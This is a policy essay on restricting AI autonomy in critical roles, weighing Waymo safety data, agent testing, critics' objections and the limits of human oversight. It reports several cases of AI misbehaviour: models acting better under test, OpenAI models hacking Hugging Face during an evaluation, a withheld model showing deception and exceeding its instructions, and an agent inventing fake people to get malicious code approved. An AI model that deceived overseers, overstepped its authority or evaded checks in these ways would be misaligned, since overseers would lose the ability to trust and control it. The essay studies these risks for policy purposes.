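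Waymo produced these figures itself, but it based them on crash reports that federal regulators require, and it published the data so that others could check the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, studied roughly 50 million of the miles. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports.

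The institute's results varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, more than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. The two studies cover different miles and probably different kinds of crash, so they do not contradict each other. The size of the reduction also depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but its estimates for human drivers are 6.71 and 1.95 respectively.

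Deaths are still too rare for a statistically meaningful comparison, and Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough to make one. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that number applies to a single unchanging system with no deaths, and Waymo's total combines many software releases. Waymo's safety comparison also leaves out motorways and includes no appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record is strong evidence for letting the cars drive alone on similar city streets, but much weaker evidence for letting them do so on snowy motorways.

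Waymo judges each new software release against its own safety criteria before approving it, and explains in a safety case why that process is adequate. It uses the crash record afterwards to check its judgement, not as the basis for approval. Even this well-tested system has some human support, with people on call to give a car extra information in confusing situations.

Regulators will rarely find safety as easy to assess in other critical roles as in driving. Human drivers provide a benchmark, minor crashes give warning before many people die, and one bad decision usually harms only a few people. A grid operator has far fewer failures to learn from, and one of them could black out a region.

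### General-purpose agents

A driverless car only has to drive, but a general-purpose agent may write software, search the web and operate other programs, so nobody can list everything it might do wrong. Bengio and colleagues described the existing tests for dangerous capabilities as spot-checks. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, but a model that fails might still succeed with different instructions, better tools or further training. They concluded that any decision that relies on a model staying below a danger threshold needs a large safety margin.

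A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. The 3/n rule works only if the trials resemble real use, so even 3 million clean tests would be poor evidence about a model that could tell tests from real use. This is a particular problem for trials like the one in the first version of SB 1011, in which people approved everything the system did. An agent could make faultless proposals for 18 months and act differently once approval ended. Crash statistics largely avoid this problem because they come from ordinary trips. A utility could partly copy this approach by ending approval first for small, reversible actions and counting the errors, though an agent that handles those well may still behave differently when more is at stake.

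Testing itself caused harm in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking abilities. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach the week before OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026).

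The incident shows that OpenAI, a leading developer, could not keep its models inside a test, so a safety case for an agent on the grid would have to cover the trial period as well as normal operation. It does not indicate how often such models would misbehave while doing ordinary work, because OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking.

Two months later, test results led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had expected to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Both faults would be serious in a control room, because human monitoring depends on honest reports from the system and a role restriction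 depends on the system staying within its authority.

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, can catch a dangerous model. It is much weaker evidence that a model that passes them is safe, since a model more skilled at deception might have done better. OpenAI also chose the standard and ran the tests itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the outcome but argued that a private company should not have made the decision. Under the *Science* paper's scheme, a government would have set the threshold and had someone else check the results.

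For now, the most promising safety case for an agent in a critical role would probably depend more on a checker that limits what the agent can do than on the agent's good behaviour. The developer and the utility would then mainly have to prove that the checker works, and it is simpler software than the agent. They would also have to show that the agent could not disable the checker, since an agent able to break into another company's computers might be able to do so. Engineers of driverless cars hardly need to consider this hazard.

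## What do critics object to, and how strong are the replies?

Published criticism of the *Science* paper does not seem to address its clause on autonomy. Critics have mostly disputed the premise that AI could cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, called such fears overblown in 2023, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*. Objections relevant to restricting AI's roles come from arguments about similar measures, such as kill switches, limits on releasing models, and rules for human oversight.

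For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 ways for AI companies to reduce large-scale risks. One was to forbid customers from using a model in high-stakes applications, which is stricter than the *Science* paper's clause and relies on the AI company to enforce it. Ratings of this ban were mixed, and some experts thought it would be hard to define and enforce, or would sacrifice health benefits. It did better when the experts chose a package of ten measures, which suggests they saw it as a supplement to audits and incident reports. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and few participants worked in industry. Participants also had to assume a competent regulator, so the results may understate their doubts about enforcement.

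### Do limits on autonomy cost too much?

If an AI system does a job better than people, a rule that keeps people in charge of it can cause avoidable deaths. Medicine provides the most persuasive example. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. The study used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

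In an earlier version of the study, Microsoft denied the physicians the textbooks and colleagues that doctors rely on in practice. This was an obvious weakness, as Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) argued in *AI vs doctors*. The 2026 version partly answers the criticism. Reference materials raised the physicians' score from 22% to 36%, still far below the AI system's. But Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not with the specialist teams that hospitals assemble for hard cases.

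The results are a good reason to give doctors the system's advice, but much weaker evidence that it should treat patients alone, because the cases were simulations and the study did not measure treatment or patient outcomes. A system acting alone would also have to choose when a risky treatment is worth trying and detect when a patient's condition no longer matches the record. The system was still wrong in about one in six of the hard cases and one in five of the emergency cases. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use the system while physicians assess them independently. Its results will be closer to the evidence a regulator would need.

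A rule requiring human approval would also preserve most of the benefit, because the doctor could still read the diagnosis and act on it. The rule would mainly hurt patients who have no doctor to give approval. A clinic without a doctor may be unable to treat them at all unless an AI system can act alone, and a sensible rule would allow for that. The *Science* paper's clause might not cover such a system, since it applies only to exceptionally capable AI. Bengio and colleagues also wanted regulators to protect low-risk uses and spare small, predictable models from needless bureaucracy. These limits answer critics better than Stuart Russell did in the University of Oxford press release. He said that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, but even if that is true, it does not show that any particular rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

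Critics also worry that rivals without limits will pull ahead. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. How much this matters depends on the role. A power grid in Ohio does not compete with one in China, so requiring human approval in Ohio would make electricity slightly more expensive but would not give a foreign rival an advantage. Banks and armies do compete across borders, so a limit in one country could put it at a disadvantage unless others adopted it too. This is why Bengio and colleagues wanted national institutions to be able to support international agreements.

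Restrictions might also weaken security. O'Grady (2026) makes this argument in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, which opposes a bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. O'Grady expects attackers to target a mandatory shutdown mechanism in the same way, and a successful attack would stop all the banks and water systems that relied on the model. He also doubts that foreign governments would buy AI that Washington could turn off.

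These are reasonable objections to a remote switch, but they mostly do not apply to a role restriction. An electricity company can require an operator's approval without giving anyone outside the company access to its systems. If the company can also run the grid by hand, as Montana's original bill would have required, it has a backup when an attacker disables the AI system. The security objection does apply to cyber defence, because an AI system that detects an intruder at night may need to disconnect the infected computer before a person can respond. A rule could permit quick, reversible actions like this and still require approval for shutting down a substation.

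### Are existing rules enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against special measures in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). According to a summary in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product, and its diffusion through society. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital or a law firm takes far longer to change how it works. Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulation already requires caution. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect organisations to trust a system with important tasks only after it has worked well in minor ones.

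These critics also doubt that competition will force everyone to cut corners. They think this depends on the industry, and point to driverless cars, where companies with poor safety records have lost out. They still want people to keep control of AI through audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and stronger versions of each sector's existing rules. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that US regulators applied sector-specific rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT.

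The example of driverless cars only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. California managed these cars without a general AI law, but it could suspend Cruise because the state already required a permit to run a car without a driver, which is a role restriction. This suggests that sector regulators can manage autonomous AI if they have the power to refuse permission. It does not show that reputation or ordinary caution would have been enough.

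One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also shows what can happen without such a power. They cite the failure of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a reason for caution. Epic, a medical records software company, supplied the tool. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it by the time outside researchers reported in 2021 that it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis at the hospital system they studied. Doctors still made the decisions, which limited the harm, but adoption in a safety-critical field was still fast enough for a bad product to spread before anyone independent had checked it.

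General-purpose agents may spread even faster, because they run on computers that organisations already own and can use software that staff already use. An electricity company would need years to replace its turbines, but it could connect an agent to its control software in an afternoon. And as oliviahelens argues, gradual early effects do not show that a technology is like earlier ones.

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They respond to an argument that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify exceptional measures, including restrictions on what companies may release. They would rather governments invest in resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, though they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to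 do so. Downes, a blogger who disagrees with them, quotes their three objections to extraordinary interventions. They say such interventions tend to act on expected harms rather than ones that have already happened, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government.

The first complaint applies to a role restriction, which is meant to act before a disaster. The others largely don't apply if a sector regulator imposes the restriction in the usual way on the company that runs the service. It is probably the least extraordinary power in the *Science* paper, and much less extraordinary than a halt on development. Narayanan and Kapoor could consistently support a rule letting an energy regulator decide when an AI system may switch power lines on its own. Their objection is strong in sectors where a regulator already has that authority,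 such as medical devices and aviation, but weak for the many critical systems whose operators can install new software without anyone's permission.

### Can people oversee AI systems effectively?

Most role restrictions rely on a person to catch the AI system's mistakes. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argued in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022) that people are often unable to do this. He reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some forbade fully automated decisions, some emphasised that staff could overrule the software, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could do what these policies expected. He also thought the policies could do harm, because they gave governments an excuse to use faulty software and let the blame for its errors fall on the clerk or judge who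 had failed to correct them.

Experiments since then mostly support him. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had six written cases to diagnose and could consult advice from ChatGPT and their normal reference sources, but did not have to follow the advice. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who saw the unaltered advice.

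Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect in breast screening. They showed 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and made 12 of those ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

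Neither experiment resembled a control room, and the researchers planted errors far more often than a good system would make them. The results therefore probably overstate how well people would catch errors in practice, since someone who has approved 5,000 sound plans in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

A person can also make a good system worse. Suppose a doctor must approve every diagnosis by a system that is right 83% of the time, like Microsoft's on the hard cases. In 1,000 cases, it is right in 830 and wrong in 170. If the doctor mistakenly overrules 5% of the right answers, about 42 patients lose a correct diagnosis. Approval then improves accuracy only if the doctor also corrects more than 42 of the 170 wrong answers, or about a quarter. If the system were right 99% of the time, the same doctor would overrule about 50 right answers and have only 10 wrong ones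 to correct, so accuracy would fall even if the doctor corrected all 10. Approval could still be worthwhile if those 10 errors were much more serious than the 50.

This matches what Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found when they combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The case for using human approval to catch ordinary mistakes therefore gets weaker as AI improves, although this is when the *Science* paper's clause would begin to apply.

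Bengio and colleagues were more worried about a system that pursues goals its operators do not share. A reviewer might be useful against such a system even if the system rarely made honest mistakes, but the system would be trying to get its plans approved. In 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several fake people to persuade the human reviewers of a public software project to accept malicious code, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

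These findings undermine some forms of role restriction more than others. They are direct evidence against relying on human approval, and probably stronger evidence against relying on human monitoring, because a monitor has to notice the error in time. A ban on AI decisions is safer only if the operator works out the answer alone, since an operator who sees the system's recommendation may simply copy it.

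The ability to return to manual control has a different weakness, because people lose skills they do not practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the decline, but it still suggests that a yearly test of manual control, like the one Montana dropped, might be too infrequent. A simple program that blocks dangerous commands has neither weakness, because its performance does not decline with fatigue or lack of practice.

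Lawmakers usually reply that better conditions will produce better oversight. The EU AI Act calls for awareness of over-reliance, but this looks inadequate given the Pakistani trial, where the physicians had just spent 20 hours learning to be critical. An early version of California's SB 1011 would have required more time and real authority to refuse, both of which would probably help more.

Green's own remedy is better. He wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed human oversight works, and then to submit that evidence to public review. Airports already test luggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images. A utility could add switching plans it knows are bad to the approval queue and count how many its operators reject. If they caught 30%, a regulator could let the safety case assume that human approval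 stops 30% of bad plans, and require other protections against the rest. This would turn Green's objection into a standard that oversight has to meet, and some human approval rules would fail it.

### Are role restrictions too weak?

Other critics think the danger lies mostly outside key societal roles. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests were not running a bank or a power grid. Techdirt reports that about 700 took part, out of 1,200 that were supposed to be isolated from one another. A rule about what AI may do on the grid would not have prevented the attack. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

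A system that can evade human control also does not need anyone to appoint it to a role, so denying it formal authority over the grid would do little to keep it from taking control.

The reply is that the clause was never meant to work alone. It appears beside other powers, such as licensing, that deal with dangers inside the developer. These critics are right about how little a role restriction can do, but that is an argument for adding other measures. It would be an argument against the restriction only if governments passed one and then felt they had done enough.

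Several proposals go further and would limit AI systems in all roles, not only critical ones. In "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued that the more control people give up to an AI system, the greater the risks to people. They ranked systems by autonomy, from programs whose output has no effect on what runs next to agents that can write and run new code without human constraints. They opposed developing the most autonomous agents for any purpose and favoured ones that leave people some control. The paper appeared about 17 months before the attack on their company.

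After another incident, this time at Anthropic, the cognitive scientist and longtime AI industry critic Gary Marcus compared open-ended AI agents with internet access to a car with defective brakes. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), he called for the US government to order a temporary recall until companies could fix them. Barnett and Scher (2025) go furthest in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, where they call for countries to build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. They eventually want countries to halt the development and deployment of the most advanced systems until researchers can justify confidence that resuming would not risk catastrophe. They acknowledge that this could take decades, would be hard to implement, and would delay AI's benefits.

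Each of these proposals would address dangers that a role restriction misses, but would also give up many more of the benefits of agents. Marcus's recall would take away agents that people use to write software or book travel, as well as those that control substations. His comparison with a car also leaves out how a regulator would know the fault was fixed. A carmaker can replace the brakes and test them, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an agent will stay within its authority. Without one, a temporary recall might last indefinitely or end whenever companies declared the problem solved. The line Mitchell and colleagues draw is clearer in principle but hard to apply, because a customer can often make a supervised agent unsupervised by changing a setting.

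Even these broader measures would miss a slower danger that Kulveit and colleagues described in "Gradual Disempowerment". They argued that companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. If AI replaces enough of what people contribute, these institutions have less reason to serve them, even if no AI system ever disobeys an instruction. People can also lose influence without formally delegating anything. A judge who reads an AI system's draft ruling and signs it has complied with any rule requiring human approval. If every judge in the country signs nearly every draft, the system is in effect deciding the cases, even if it is an ordinary chatbot with no autonomy.

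Lawmakers have only partial remedies. A court could require judges to record a provisional decision before they see the AI system's, and publish how often the two differ and which one prevails. This would keep the judges in practice and show whether they were still making decisions themselves. It would also take up much of the time the AI system was supposed to save, so courts with long backlogs would be under pressure to drop the requirement.
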